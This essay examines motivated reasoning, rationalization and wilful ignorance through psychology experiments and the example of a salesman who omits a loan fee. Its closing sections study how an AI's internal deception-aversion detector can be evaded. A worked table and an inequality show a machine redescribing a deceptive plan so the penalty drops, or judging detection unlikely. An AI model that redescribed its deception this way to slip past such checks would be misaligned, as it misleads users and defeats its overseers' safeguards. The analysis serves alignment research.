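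The designer stops looking for flaws early, without ever deciding to deceive herself. Since she has found none, she may take that as a sign that there are none. Byrnes thinks this is why organisations bring in a "red team", a separate group whose job is to find the weaknesses in a plan. They want the plan to fail, so the thought that it will fail, which puts off the designer, appeals to them.

People sometimes want things one wouldn't expect. Byrnes mentions small children who make a show of being unable to do something easy, such as picking up a bowl, because they want to prove that an adult's request was unreasonable. A child like this easily thinks of reasons why they can't pick up the bowl.

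Byrnes offers the widget story as one way motivated reasoning might unfold, but he does not test it. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez published experiments on when people stop looking for information, and their results fit the story quite well. In one experiment, volunteers judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, each with some information about him, most of it bad. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, in a passage quoted by Decision Science News, volunteers who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say about him, while those who disliked him turned over a few and stopped.

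In the other experiment, which Gilbert also describes in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, Ditto and Lopez told volunteers they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each volunteer put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited. Some believed the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others believed it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The people for whom green meant good news waited much longer before deciding the test was over. In Byrnes's terms, they kept watching because they liked the ending "and then it turns green".

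People do not avoid every unwelcome possibility. Most can find out whether they packed an umbrella without any motivated reasoning. Byrnes's explanation is that someone who is wrong about the umbrella gets wet, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches people to check. Motivated reasoning is more common in politics, where a false belief rarely harms the believer directly. The salesman's position is more like the voter's, because if he is wrong about how fair his pitch was, the harm falls on the customer.

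### Anxious rumination

Byrnes himself raises an obvious counterexample to the widget story. A teenager has not come home by curfew, and a parent thinks that the child may be injured, arrested or murdered. These endings are all dreadful, yet the parent easily keeps imagining more. If people needed an appealing ending to keep searching, the parent would have to want the child to be in danger. Byrnes thinks this is true only in rare cases, such as a parent who had argued against letting the child go out and now half wants to be proved right.

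He therefore distinguishes two kinds of attention. He calls attention voluntary when the brain's main reinforcement-learning system controls it through valence, meaning that the person attends to something because they want to. They may wish they didn't want to, as when someone keeps checking what a former partner has posted online. His definition counts such urges as voluntary, although people often describe them as involuntary. He calls attention involuntary when anything else controls it. A badly itching arm, for example, seizes attention by a route that probably runs from the nerves through the brainstem and bypasses motivation.

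Byrnes describes involuntary attention as a constraint on which thoughts are possible. When a person has a severe itch, almost every thought they can have is about the itch. The brain drops such a thought because it is unpleasant, then finds another that is also about the itch, or the same one again. Byrnes believes the bodily feeling of anxiety has the same effect on the parent. The parent can think only about that feeling and its supposed causes, so the frightening stories keep coming even though the parent doesn't want them.

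This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. The theory can cite negative valence if an engineer avoids thinking about the flaws in her widget, and involuntary attention if she instead lies awake thinking about nothing else. To predict which will happen, one would need to measure how strongly anxiety holds her attention without relying on what she thinks about. Strong arousal might indicate this, and the theory would then predict that mildly unwelcome thoughts are easier to avoid than terrifying ones.

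### Does reward train beliefs directly?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has proposed that motivated reasoning is reinforcement learning misapplied to belief. Learning from reward works well for actions. Someone who is mauled by a lion should become less inclined to go where lions are. The same kind of learning would be disastrous for perception, because the sight of a lion is unpleasant, and a brain that learned to avoid unpleasant perceptions would stop seeing lions. Reasoning falls somewhere in between. Thinking about an unpaid tax bill is unpleasant, and if the brain treats that thought as it would a bad plan, the person learns not to think about tax.

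Alexander and Byrnes would predict much the same thing about the tax bill, because both believe that thinking is partly an action that reward can train. Their predictions differ if reward can also change the belief itself. A man ashamed of being poor can try to earn more, or he can adopt the theory that the rich have all sold out and that his poverty reflects well on him. If the relief directly strengthens the theory, he might keep it even while looking at the evidence against it. On Byrnes's account, he has to avoid that evidence, because it would otherwise correct his belief. In Kunda's experiments, people moved only part of the way towards the belief they wanted, which suggests that any direct influence of reward on belief is limited but doesn't rule it out. The anxious parent is also a problem for Alexander, since the punishment for each frightening thought ought to make it less frequent.

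Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, offer a third explanation, which doesn't depend on reward in the same way. They picture a decision as a network of linked elements, including facts, preferences and feelings, that settles into whatever state makes the elements fit together best. As a conclusion begins to emerge, it changes how strong the evidence seems, and evidence that doesn't fit loses weight. Wishes and existing beliefs are also elements, so the same process can produce both motivated reasoning and confirmation bias. If they are right, someone can read everything on both sides and still come out biased, because the distortion happens while he puts the evidence together. Simon and Read largely set aside how people select evidence, which Byrnes explains, and both accounts could be partly right.

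### The same pattern without a wish

All these explanations assume that wishes affect reasoning. In the 1970s, critics argued that the experiments had not shown this, because people's existing beliefs could explain every result. Kunda applied this criticism to earlier enzyme-test studies by Ditto and his colleagues, in which people who received a bad result rated the test as less accurate than people who received a good one did. Students generally assume they are healthy, so they may doubt a bad result because it seems unlikely rather than because it is frightening.

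A numerical example shows how reasonable this can be. Suppose a student believes, on good grounds, that there is a 1% chance that she has the deficiency, and that the test gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not someone has it. After a bad result, the probability that she has it is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1),

or about 8%. She should think that the test is probably wrong, even if she doesn't mind at all about being ill. After a good result, she should think that it is almost certainly right. The paper strip has the same weakness. A volunteer who assumes that she is healthy expects the strip to turn green if green means healthy, so she might wait a long time for the change without hoping for anything.

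Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experiments on political bias can't show whether wanting a conclusion to be true changes how people judge the evidence. In the first, which they call Outcome Switching, everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but some are given a politically welcome conclusion and others an unwelcome one. In the second, Party Cues, everyone reads the same information, but it is endorsed by either their own side or the other side. Both experiments assign people at random, which normally allows researchers to infer causes. But switching the conclusion changes how well it fits readers' existing beliefs as well as how much they like it, and switching the source may change how reliable the information seems. Edwards and Smith (1996) already regarded it as widely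 accepted that people scrutinise an argument more closely when it goes against their prior beliefs, which could happen even if they had no wish for either conclusion to be true.

Random assignment does solve the problem when it changes only what people want. In a 1951 experiment by Marks, children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a pack, knowing how many pictures it contained. More of them guessed that they would draw a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one. The children could learn nothing about the pack from the rule about points, so prior beliefs can't explain the difference. But they may have been more willing to guess a picture without believing that one was more likely.

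Klein and Kunda used a similar design for judgements about a person. Their volunteers expected to play a history quiz with a man as their partner or opponent, and first saw him get a perfect score on some sample questions. Future partners judged him better at history than future opponents did. The opponents also thought that luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student was better at it, which made his score less impressive, but they still rated him above average. As Kunda's theory predicts, people favoured the conclusion they wanted only as far as they could find reasons for it.

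Another approach is to compare people who probably share beliefs but have different things at stake. In 1987 Kunda gave volunteers an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as minor. Men and women who consumed a lot of caffeine presumably had similar beliefs about it, so the women's doubts probably came from what they stood to lose.

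Researchers can also measure wishes and beliefs separately. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, did this before the 2016 American presidential election, when many people wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 811. About half of the 811 wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. Each person moved a slider to show who they thought would win and how confident they were. They then read about polls that pointed to a victory for either Trump or Clinton, and moved the slider again.

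People changed their beliefs more when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. They showed no sign of the usual confirmation bias. They moved further when the polls contradicted their expectations, mostly because many had begun close to certain and had no room to become more confident. Among the 370 who had started with moderate or low confidence, the median shift towards the polls was 3.08 points for welcome polls and 0.71 for unwelcome ones, on a scale where 50 meant complete confidence. The shift was almost the same whether the polls matched their expectations or contradicted them (1.78 points against 2.01).

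This is good evidence that wishes matter separately from expectations, at least for elections, though the effect was small. The researchers did not assign people a preferred candidate, so the two sides may have differed in other ways, such as how much they trusted polls favouring the other side. But when the researchers left out people who had been almost certain from the start, supporters of both candidates showed a similar bias, which makes a cause peculiar to one side less likely.

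In a 2024 study that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of a made-up study of the policy, some without knowing its results. Ratings from people who didn't know the results show what they thought of the methods alone, which gives a baseline that many studies of motivated reasoning lack. Both wishes and prior beliefs biased the judgements of people who knew the results.

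Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that motivated reasoning is real and that most biased judgements probably come from a mixture of wishes and beliefs. Researchers still disagree about how common it is. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research does not justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable. Measuring wishes and beliefs separately does not fully solve the problem of telling them apart, because a man's support for a policy and his belief that it works may each be the cause of the other. The same difficulty arises if the salesman dismisses a complaint that he misled someone. He wants to think of himself as honest, but he has also believed for years that he is, perhaps with good reason, and we can't tell from his reaction alone whether the wish or the belief made him dismiss the complaint.

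## Rationalization: keeping the act and changing its description

Rationalization means constructing an acceptable reason for an act chosen for other reasons. The salesman left out the fee because he wanted the commission. When the customer complains, he tells himself that people stop listening when they hear too many numbers. That may well be true, but it isn't why he left the fee out. Redescription changes what he thinks he did: "I misled her" becomes "I kept it simple". Rationalization and redescription often occur together, because a kind reason for the omission makes "keeping it simple" seem a natural name for it. But he can also give a reason without renaming the act ("I misled her, but she badly needed the loan"), or rename it without giving a reason.

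### Would he accept it from someone else?

If the salesman tells his manager that he was keeping it simple but privately thinks he misled the customer, he is lying to the manager. He hasn't redescribed the act to himself, and he still feels uneasy. If he instead checks the contract and finds that the bank abolished the second-year fee last month, he is right to drop the word "misleading". This is honest reclassification, because he has learned a fact about the loan. He might also conclude, after some thought, that adults should read what they sign and that sellers owe them nothing more. Many people would disagree, but it could be a sincere change of mind.

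The new description could also be a rationalization, and an observer might not be able to tell. One test is whether he would accept it if someone did the same thing to him. Suppose a dealer sells him a car without mentioning a charge that falls due in the second year. He probably believes that buyers should look after themselves if he blames himself for not reading the contract, but probably not if he is furious with the dealer.

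People can fail this test for good reasons. A surgeon might spare a frightened patient the details of an operation but want to hear all of them if she were the patient, because she would understand them. She should therefore imagine being as frightened, and as ignorant of surgery, as he is. Passing the test doesn't make an act honest, either. A man who thinks everyone cheats, and stays calm when others cheat him, is consistent but still deceives his customers. People can also be lenient with themselves when they imagine how they would react, so how the salesman behaved the last time a dealer did this to him is better evidence than what he says he would do.

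### Why a disliked word seems not to fit

Someone who believes his wallet is full can look inside and find it empty, but the salesman can't find out whether an omission is "misleading" just by looking. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes gives another reason why such words are easy to reinterpret. He thinks the brain uses valence to keep or discard thoughts but also senses it, much as it senses hunger, and the world-model learns to predict it like any other sensation. The brain groups things into concepts by comparing many features, such as how they look and sound, and Byrnes claims that valence is an important one.

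People's feelings about a thing affect how they categorize it more for some concepts than for others. Disliking hummingbirds doesn't stop anyone from counting them as birds, but a "pest" is by definition something unwelcome. Confusion arises when people treat a word as purely descriptive even though their feelings help decide what it covers. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes gives the example of a person who likes religion, dislikes Scientology, and tends to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. To this person, it doesn't seem to belong with the others. Byrnes calls this gerrymandering the concept. "Religion" covers everything from ancient Shinto rituals to trinkets from a Vatican gift shop, so anyone who strongly likes or dislikes all of it will either misjudge some cases or move the boundary of the concept to fit the judgement.

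Some made-up numbers show how this could happen to the word "misleading". Suppose the brain scores each sales pitch on two features. One is whether the customer ends up with a false belief (1 if so, 0 if not), and the other is how the person thinking about the pitch feels about it (from −1 for bad to 1 for good). A typical case of misleading someone scores (1, −1), and a typical case of simplifying scores (0, 1). The salesman feels good about his own pitch, so it scores (1, 1). Its squared distance from each typical case is

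misleading: (1 − 1)² + (1 − (−1))² = 4

simplifying: (1 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 1

and he classes it as simplifying. If he left his feelings out, the distances would be 0 and 1, and he would class it as misleading. The customer, who feels bad about the same pitch once she learns of the fee, gets 0 and 5. Asking the salesman to imagine himself as the buyer changes how he feels about the pitch without changing the facts, which may be why it can change the word he uses.

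A salesman who sorts his acts in this way may never think "I am misleading her", because "misleading" doesn't seem to fit. Unlike someone who drops a thought because it hurts, he then has no unease to escape and no avoidance to notice in himself.

Byrnes regards the influence of valence on concepts as partly useful, not simply a defect. Brains build world-models to make decisions, which depend heavily on whether things are good or bad. Valence can also be weak evidence about facts, since bad traits tend to go together. For instance, murderers are more likely than other people to be dishonest.

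The evidence that valence shapes categories is indirect. Byrnes discusses a 2000 study in which Finucane and colleagues asked people about technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. People tended to rate a technology as high in benefit and low in risk, or the reverse, especially when they had to answer quickly. Reading that the benefits were high also tended to lower their estimates of the risks. Their general liking or disliking of a technology seems to have influenced their answers to factual questions. But Byrnes suggests that some people may have taken "How beneficial is it?" to mean "Is it good, all things considered?", in which case they misunderstood the question rather than held biased beliefs. A more direct test would ask people to classify identical acts, some their own and some other people's.

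Byrnes's account also implies that a soothing phrase can become less soothing over time. He thinks that when two ways of seeing something repeatedly bring each other to mind, such as resolving to go to the gym and thinking of its noise and cold, each takes on some of the other's valence. If "keeping it simple" keeps reminding the salesman of "misleading her", the new phrase should gradually become less comfortable and the old one less painful, so he might end up calling the pitch misleading and not minding much.

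### Euphemisms and moral disengagement

People only need to excuse conduct that conflicts with something they care about. Byrnes says that someone who values being a good friend may well be a bad one, but will then feel bad about it, deny it, avoid the question or find some other excuse. If they do none of these, he concludes that they don't value being a good friend after all.

The psychologist Albert Bandura had earlier developed a similar idea in much more detail. He argued that people normally reproach themselves when they break their own moral standards, but can avoid this through what he called moral disengagement. They can use euphemisms, as when an army "services a target" or a company "lets people go". They can also appeal to a worthy cause, compare what they did with something worse, play down the harm, or blame or dehumanize the victim. They can pass responsibility to a superior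 or spread it across a group. The salesman could use most of these methods. He might say that other lenders hide far bigger fees, or that head office wrote the script. Blaming head office lets him feel less responsible for the act without changing its description, since he can still call the script misleading.

In a 1975 experiment that Bandura cites, Diener and colleagues found that people treated a passive stranger more aggressively when the experimenters called the activity a game than when they called it aggression. This suggests that a label can affect what people do as well as how they feel afterwards. However, the word "game" may also have led people to believe that the stranger had agreed to take part and that rough treatment was within the rules, so some of them may have made an honest mistake about what they were doing. The experimenters also supplied the label, so the result doesn't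 show whether people look for one when they need it.

### A six that did not count

In *Justified ethicality*, Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) left people to find their own excuse. Each participant rolled a die under a cup, looked at it privately, and earned money according to the number they reported. Some could roll three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted.

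Nobody else saw the die, so the researchers couldn't tell who was lying. They could only compare a group's reports with what chance would produce. Honest people would report a six about 17% of the time, and their reports would average 3.5. If everyone reported the highest of three rolls, the share of sixes would be 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%, and the average would be nearly 5. People who cared only about the money would always report a six. Shalvi and colleagues found evidence that people reported the highest of their three rolls.

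Suppose participants are paid for the number they report, and only their first die roll counts. One rolls a two, then a six, then a four, and reports a six. Another rolls once, gets a two, and also reports a six. Both tell the same lie for the same money, and nobody can catch either of them, but the participant with three rolls can think, "I did roll a six." People lied less when they could see only one roll. Seeing a better roll that didn't count also made people judge such lies as less unethical. Shalvi and colleagues conclude that people value justifications that let them lie for money while still feeling honest.

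This experiment comes close to isolating redescription, because the extra rolls changed neither the payment nor the risk. It also suggests that an available excuse can lead people to lie, as well as soothe them afterward. Some participants who saw three rolls would probably have told the truth if they had seen only one.

The reports do not show what people told themselves, though. Seeing a six may just have brought that number to mind or made the money more tempting. Bassarak (2017) points out that the participants had both rolled the extra numbers and seen them, so either the rolling or the seeing could have provided the excuse.

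Ambiguity may also offer an excuse. In *Justifications Shape Ethical Blind Spots*, Pittarello, Leib and colleagues asked people to report the die closest to where a cross had just been on a computer screen. They suggest that when the answer is ambiguous, people's attention shifts towards the tempting number, and that this shift determines how much they lie. If so, some participants may hardly have known that they were giving a wrong answer.

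People seldom lie as much as they could, even when nobody can catch them. *Self-serving justifications*, a review of the research, attributes this restraint to the threat that lying "too much" poses to their view of themselves. With a good excuse, a person can presumably tell more lies before feeling that threat.

### Choosing not to know

The participants with three rolls knew which roll counted, but people in a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang could avoid knowing what their choice would do. Each person chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, and the choice also determined whether a stranger got $1 or $5. When the payoffs were in plain view and taking $6 left the stranger with $1, most people took the $5. In another version, people could see which option was better for the stranger only by clicking a button, which was free. Many didn't click, and a larger share of people took the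 $6 than when the payoffs were in plain view.

The finding has held up well. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, with 6,531 participants. They found that 40% of people avoided easily obtainable information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

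People who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more likely to act generously than people who were told automatically, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Some people may not have clicked because they couldn't be bothered, but if people had skipped the information at random, the two groups would have been equally generous. Nor can the results come only from selfish people who would take the money either way, because telling them the consequences wouldn't change what they did. At least some people seem to be generous when they know the consequences but prefer not to find out. Vu and colleagues suggest that these people want to think of themselves as altruistic, and that ignorance lets them do so while keeping the money. A mixture of laziness and selfishness could produce a similar pattern, so the data support this explanation but don't prove it.

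Someone who doesn't click doesn't need to redescribe his act, because he can truthfully say he didn't know he was hurting anyone. He is like the woman who leaves her bank statement unopened, except that the harm he avoids learning about falls on someone else. He still fails the earlier test, because he would hardly accept "I didn't know" from someone who could have found out by pressing a button.

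Vu has since suggested that a strongly moralistic tone makes wilful ignorance more likely because it threatens people's self-image, though she adds that researchers still need to test this systematically. If she is right, making the thought "I am hurting someone" more painful could make people less likely to check whether it is true.

### Coming to believe what one said

After telling a lie, people can come to believe it, which makes it less of a lie. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, they may do this because holding inconsistent thoughts is unpleasant and people try to relieve the discomfort. In his 1959 experiment with Carlsmith, people who received $1 for praising a boring task talked themselves into mildly liking it. Those who received $20 gave it a nearly neutral average rating (−0.05), much closer to that of people who hadn't had to praise it. The $20 was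 reason enough to have lied. The people who received $1 had no such excuse and couldn't take their words back, so they changed their opinion of the task. They could then describe what they had done as telling someone the task was fun, which they now more or less believed, instead of as lying for a dollar.

Instead of varying the payment, later researchers mostly varied how much choice people had. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that this was voluntary or told them to do it. Students who believe they chose freely can't blame the experimenter, so the theory predicts that their opinions will shift further towards what they wrote. Many experiments found this, but Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, had reason to doubt them because the groups often contained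 only about 20 people and some of the effects were implausibly large. In a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, with 10 people in each group, the difference was 2.40 standard deviations. Two meta-analyses found average differences of 0.81 and 0.51.

Vaidis and colleagues ran a replication based on that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 students. In nearly all the laboratories, the unwelcome essay argued for higher tuition fees. The researchers stressed to 1,891 of the students who wrote it that they had a free choice, and gave another 1,725 little choice. The remaining 1,282 wrote a neutral essay, also with free choice. Afterwards everyone rated the proposal on a nine-point scale, and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

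Students who had argued for the unwelcome proposal ended up with a different attitude to it from students who had written the neutral essay. Sleegers, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, said that this effect tends to support the core of the theory. A simpler explanation is that students who spent time listing arguments for higher fees may have found some of them good and sincerely changed their minds. Comparing students given free choice with those given little choice should have separated this from rationalization, because both groups wrote the same kind of essay, but their attitudes did not differ significantly.

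The failure doesn't refute the theory. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students with little choice were also contradicting themselves, and may have felt some dissonance before attributing it to their instructions. Sleegers (2024), in the reply to commentaries *When replication fails*, discusses problems with how the experiment manipulated perceived choice. If the students who were supposed to feel compelled felt nearly as free as the others, the comparison could not have revealed much. Writing an essay for an experimenter is also a milder offence than lying to someone's face, as Festinger and Carlsmith's participants did. Still, Festinger and Carlsmith's result comes from the same era of small experiments, and it now looks less secure than textbooks suggest.

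### Can rationalization be useful?

Other evidence suggests that people adjust what they want to fit what they think they did. In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, people wrongly believed they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had picked Greece came to like it more. They hadn't picked anything, so an existing preference can't explain the change. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) asks why evolution would have given people such an odd habit.

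Cushman defines rationalization as working out, after acting, which beliefs and desires would have made the act rational, and then often adopting them. This seems to spread mistakes from actions to beliefs. Someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room should turn around rather than decide that the cookies must be in the living room.

But Cushman argues that many acts come from instinct, habit or social norms, which contain information that a person's reasoning lacks. An infant who crawls to a high edge pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has invented a reason for pulling back, but the belief is true and will be useful later. In Fiji, pregnant women follow taboos against certain seafoods, most of which are toxic. A woman who avoids these seafoods only because others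 do could conclude from her own behaviour that they are dangerous, and then also keep them away from sick people. Cushman calls such a conclusion a useful fiction.

He adds that people should draw these conclusions roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, so that

P(belief | act) is proportional to P(act | belief) × P(belief).

Someone who recoils from a snake could explain the reaction equally well by supposing that snakes bite or that snakes shoot crossbows. Under the rule, the person would choose biting because it was far more plausible to begin with.

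By the same rule, the salesman's behaviour is evidence that he wanted the commission. Suppose he starts out thinking it equally likely that he wanted the commission or wanted to make things easy for the customer. He then notices that he left out the fee but mentioned every attractive feature of the loan. Suppose the probability of his doing this was 0.9 if he wanted the commission, but 0.3 if he wanted to make things easy, since he would then probably have dropped some of the attractive features too. The probability that he wanted the commission rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Careful inference from his own behaviour would therefore lead him towards the explanation he is trying to avoid. Cushman's theory works best when people have no reason for what they did and need one, whereas the salesman already has a rational reason and needs a respectable one.

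The information in a habit also depends on what trained it. If commissions taught the salesman to skip the fee, the habit reflects what closes a sale, and he would be wrong to infer that customers don't care about fees. Cushman accepts that rationalization sometimes does harm and claims only that on average it benefits the person who rationalizes, but the harm may fall on someone else.

A rationalization can be useful without being true. In a commentary on Cushman's article, Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes improves people's decisions by making their beliefs less accurate. Cushman allows that some rationalization probably evolved to persuade others, since people who believe their own story tell it more convincingly. A salesman who doesn't tell customers about a loan's fee may well sell more loans if he sincerely thinks he is keeping things simple.

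## What an internal aversion detector responds to and how it misses

Any mechanism inside the salesman's head can respond only to how he represents the sale, because it has no access to his customer's mind. A machine's aversion detector has the same limit. The designers want to punish deception, but they can only connect the punishment to a pattern of activity inside the machine that they hope occurs whenever it deceives.

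Brains face a similar difficulty, which Byrnes calls a symbol grounding problem in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He believes that people learn their concepts from scratch, so the genome can't specify which neurons will stand for a friend or a stranger. He proposes that innate circuits respond to sensory cues such as faces, voices and the skittering of a spider, and that predictors then learn which thoughts accompany them. But deception has no characteristic look or sound. For human emotions, Byrnes suggests programmers might let a machine watch people on YouTube until it forms its own concepts, then search for the relevant ones and label them. They could try the same with deception, but the detector would then depend on whether they had found the right concept and on when the machine uses it.

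### Generalizing before and after the reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses spiders to explain how a thought alone can bring on a punishment. A big spider nearby is dangerous whether a person sees it or only has good reason to believe it is there. Evolution could give the brain a circuit that detects the sight of a spider, but not one that directly detects an unseen spider. The only clue is that thinking about an unseen spider involves many of the same concepts as seeing one.

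Suppose the brain generalizes only in what it learns from the reward signal, which Byrnes calls generalization downstream of reward. Seeing a spider hurts, and because an unseen spider is similar, the person at first expects that to hurt too. But no punishment comes while the spider is out of view, so the person gradually learns the difference. For example, if seeing the spider gives a reward of −8, the person at first expects −8 from an unseen spider too. If each experience corrects half the error, that expectation goes from −8 to −4, −2 and −1, and soon to almost zero. The person learns to close their eyes when they see a spider, which avoids the punishment even though the spider is still there.

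The brain could also generalize upstream, before it issues the reward signal. A learned predictor would read the person's thoughts, detect the resemblance, and set off the innate reaction. The thought of the unseen spider would then bring a real punishment, so experience wouldn't teach the person that it is harmless, and closing their eyes would no longer help. Byrnes thinks that human brains do this, which would explain why someone can feel sudden pleasure on realizing that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he says that seeing a spider generally produces a stronger reaction than expecting one.

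A useful aversion to deceiving would need upstream generalization. Without it, a machine punished for the exact thought "I am deceiving her" would soon learn that every other way of thinking about the same act was safe. But upstream generalization also creates a new way out, because replacing the thought that triggers the punishment can end it. A person who closes their eyes to a spider still believes it is there and feels afraid. If they become convinced that it was only a shadow, the predictor has much less to respond to, and they feel better.

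A person who makes that mistake about a spider corrects it by looking again, but the salesman can look again and still describe what he's doing as "keeping it simple". How much relief he gets depends on how far the predictor generalizes from the thoughts it learned from. The new description still includes the customer and the fee, so it may leave him slightly uneasy.

### Five ways to miss someone's suffering

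The closest human case in Byrnes's work is what he calls Sympathy Reward. He proposes that the brain issues a negative reward when a friend, or someone the person admires, seems to be suffering, and a positive one when that friend or admired person seems happy. Like the aversion detector, Sympathy Reward depends on what the person thinks is happening.

Suppose the customer finds out about the fee, can't pay it, and comes back to the branch in tears. Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail, and the salesman could manage any of them:

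- He thinks about his next appointment and pays her no attention.
- He pays attention to her without really seeing a person, perhaps because he is looking at an account number.
- He sees her as an enemy who has come to make trouble for him.
- He sees her as unimportant, one borrower among hundreds.
- He decides that she is actually fine, since people always find the money somehow.

Byrnes doesn't write this as an equation, but his description comes close to

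sympathy reward = person × side × importance × welfare.

Here "person" is 1 if the salesman is thinking of her as a person and 0 if not. "Side" is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, "importance" runs from 0 to 1, and "welfare" is how well she seems to be doing, from −10 to 10. She is equally badly off in each of the following cases. If he sees her situation clearly, the result might be 1 × 1 × 1 × (−8), or −8. If he ignores her or sees only an account number, it is 0. If he treats her as an enemy, it is +8, and her tears please him. If her importance falls to 0.1, it is −0.8, and he feels only mildly bad. If he thinks she is doing all right, with a welfare of 2, it is +2, and he feels quite good.

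He can do most of this without believing anything false. She is one borrower among hundreds, and she does have an account number. Only the idea that she is fine is plainly mistaken, so more accurate beliefs would prevent just some of the failures.

Byrnes calls these failures false negatives and claims that people are motivated to cause them. Sympathy with someone who is suffering is unpleasant, so it gives the salesman a reason to help the customer, but also a reason to stop feeling sympathy by any of the five routes. The easiest is to look away and think about something else. According to Byrnes, the puzzle is why people don't do this every time.

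He suggests several reasons. People enjoy imagining that others admire them for their compassion, which he attributes to a related signal called Approval Reward. Anxiety can also hold their attention on the sufferer involuntarily. The other reasons are love and perhaps an innate drive to think about other people. If this is right, sympathy alone doesn't reliably produce help, and a machine with only an equivalent of sympathy might usually look away.

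False positives are also possible, as when someone worries about the welfare of a teddy bear. Byrnes thinks people have less reason to seek these out than false negatives, but anxiety can produce them. A person with a gnawing worry that insects are suffering on a vast scale may build a story that explains the feeling, whether or not the story is true.

This account is Byrnes's theory, and he cites no experiments for it. When a reader proposed some, he replied that he could easily explain the results whichever way they came out, so those results would give the theory little support. His claim about looking away does fit the experiments in which people didn't click a free button that would have told them how their choice affected a stranger. But those experiments don't show that people come to see a sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant in order to feel better.

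### What a milder description is worth

The figures in this example are invented, because Byrnes gives none for how a detector might affect a choice between plans. A machine is selling the same loan. Its honest plan, which mentions the fee, is worth 6. Its deceptive plan, which leaves the fee out, is worth 10 because more customers sign. The aversion detector subtracts 15 times *m* from a plan's value, where *m* measures how well the machine's description of the plan matches the concept "deception", from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. Finding and keeping up a milder description subtracts another 0.5.

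| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 |
| Deceptive, described as deception (*m* = 1) | 10 − 15 | −5 |
| Deceptive, redescribed (*m* = 0.2) | 10 − 3 − 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Redescribed, with a 10% chance of losing 20 | 10 − 3 − 0.5 − 2 | 4.5 |
| Redescribed, after retraining the detector (*m* = 0.6) | 10 − 9 − 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the machine describes its plan as deception, the detector works as intended and the honest plan scores well above the deceptive one. When the machine redescribes the deceptive plan, that plan's score rises by 11.5 points, just enough to exceed the honest plan's, even though it still misleads the customer to the same extent.

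To find the general condition, let *D* be the value of the deceptive plan, *H* the value of the honest one, *c* the cost of redescribing and *L* the expected loss from being caught. The redescribed plan wins if

D − 15m − c − L > H,

or, rearranged,

D − H > 15m + c + L.

Deception is favored when its gain exceeds the sum of the remaining penalty, the effort of redescribing and the expected loss from being caught. Here the gain is 4. With no risk of being caught, the sum is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so deception is favored. It would not be if the best available description had an *m* above about 0.23.

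Making the penalty larger helps only if the machine can't find a much milder description of the plan. With a multiplier of 30 instead of 15, the redescribed plan scores 10 − 6 − 0.5, or 3.5, and the honest option scores higher. But a description with an *m* of 0.1 would bring the plan's score back up to 6.5. The larger penalty also increases the gain from redescribing the plan, because the plan now scores −20 under its plain name.

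The risk of being caught doesn't depend on what the machine calls its act. A 10% chance of losing 20 points lowers the redescribed plan's score by 2, which is enough for the honest plan to score higher. In this example, any chance above 2.5% would be enough. However, the machine acts on its own estimate of that chance. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. He worries that a far more capable machine could think of lies for which getting caught would be wildly implausible. The expected loss would then be negligible, and the redescribed plan would again score 6.5.

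Byrnes also argues against this worry. He notices that he fears being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't much mind, yet readily says things that will annoy them if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he mainly takes pride in being honest. This pride could survive without any risk of exposure, but it is vulnerable to redescription too, since the salesman can be proud of his honesty if he thinks he only kept things simple.

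Retraining the detector to recognize the mild description as deception raises *m* from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the score to 0.5. This works in the example, but it may cause false positives. Suppose the machine has another plan, worth 8, to leave out a paragraph of jargon that makes no difference to the customer, and it honestly describes this as keeping it simple. If the retrained detector reads only that description, it subtracts 9, and the plan's score falls to −1. The machine might then read the jargon to everyone, or look for yet another name for leaving it out.

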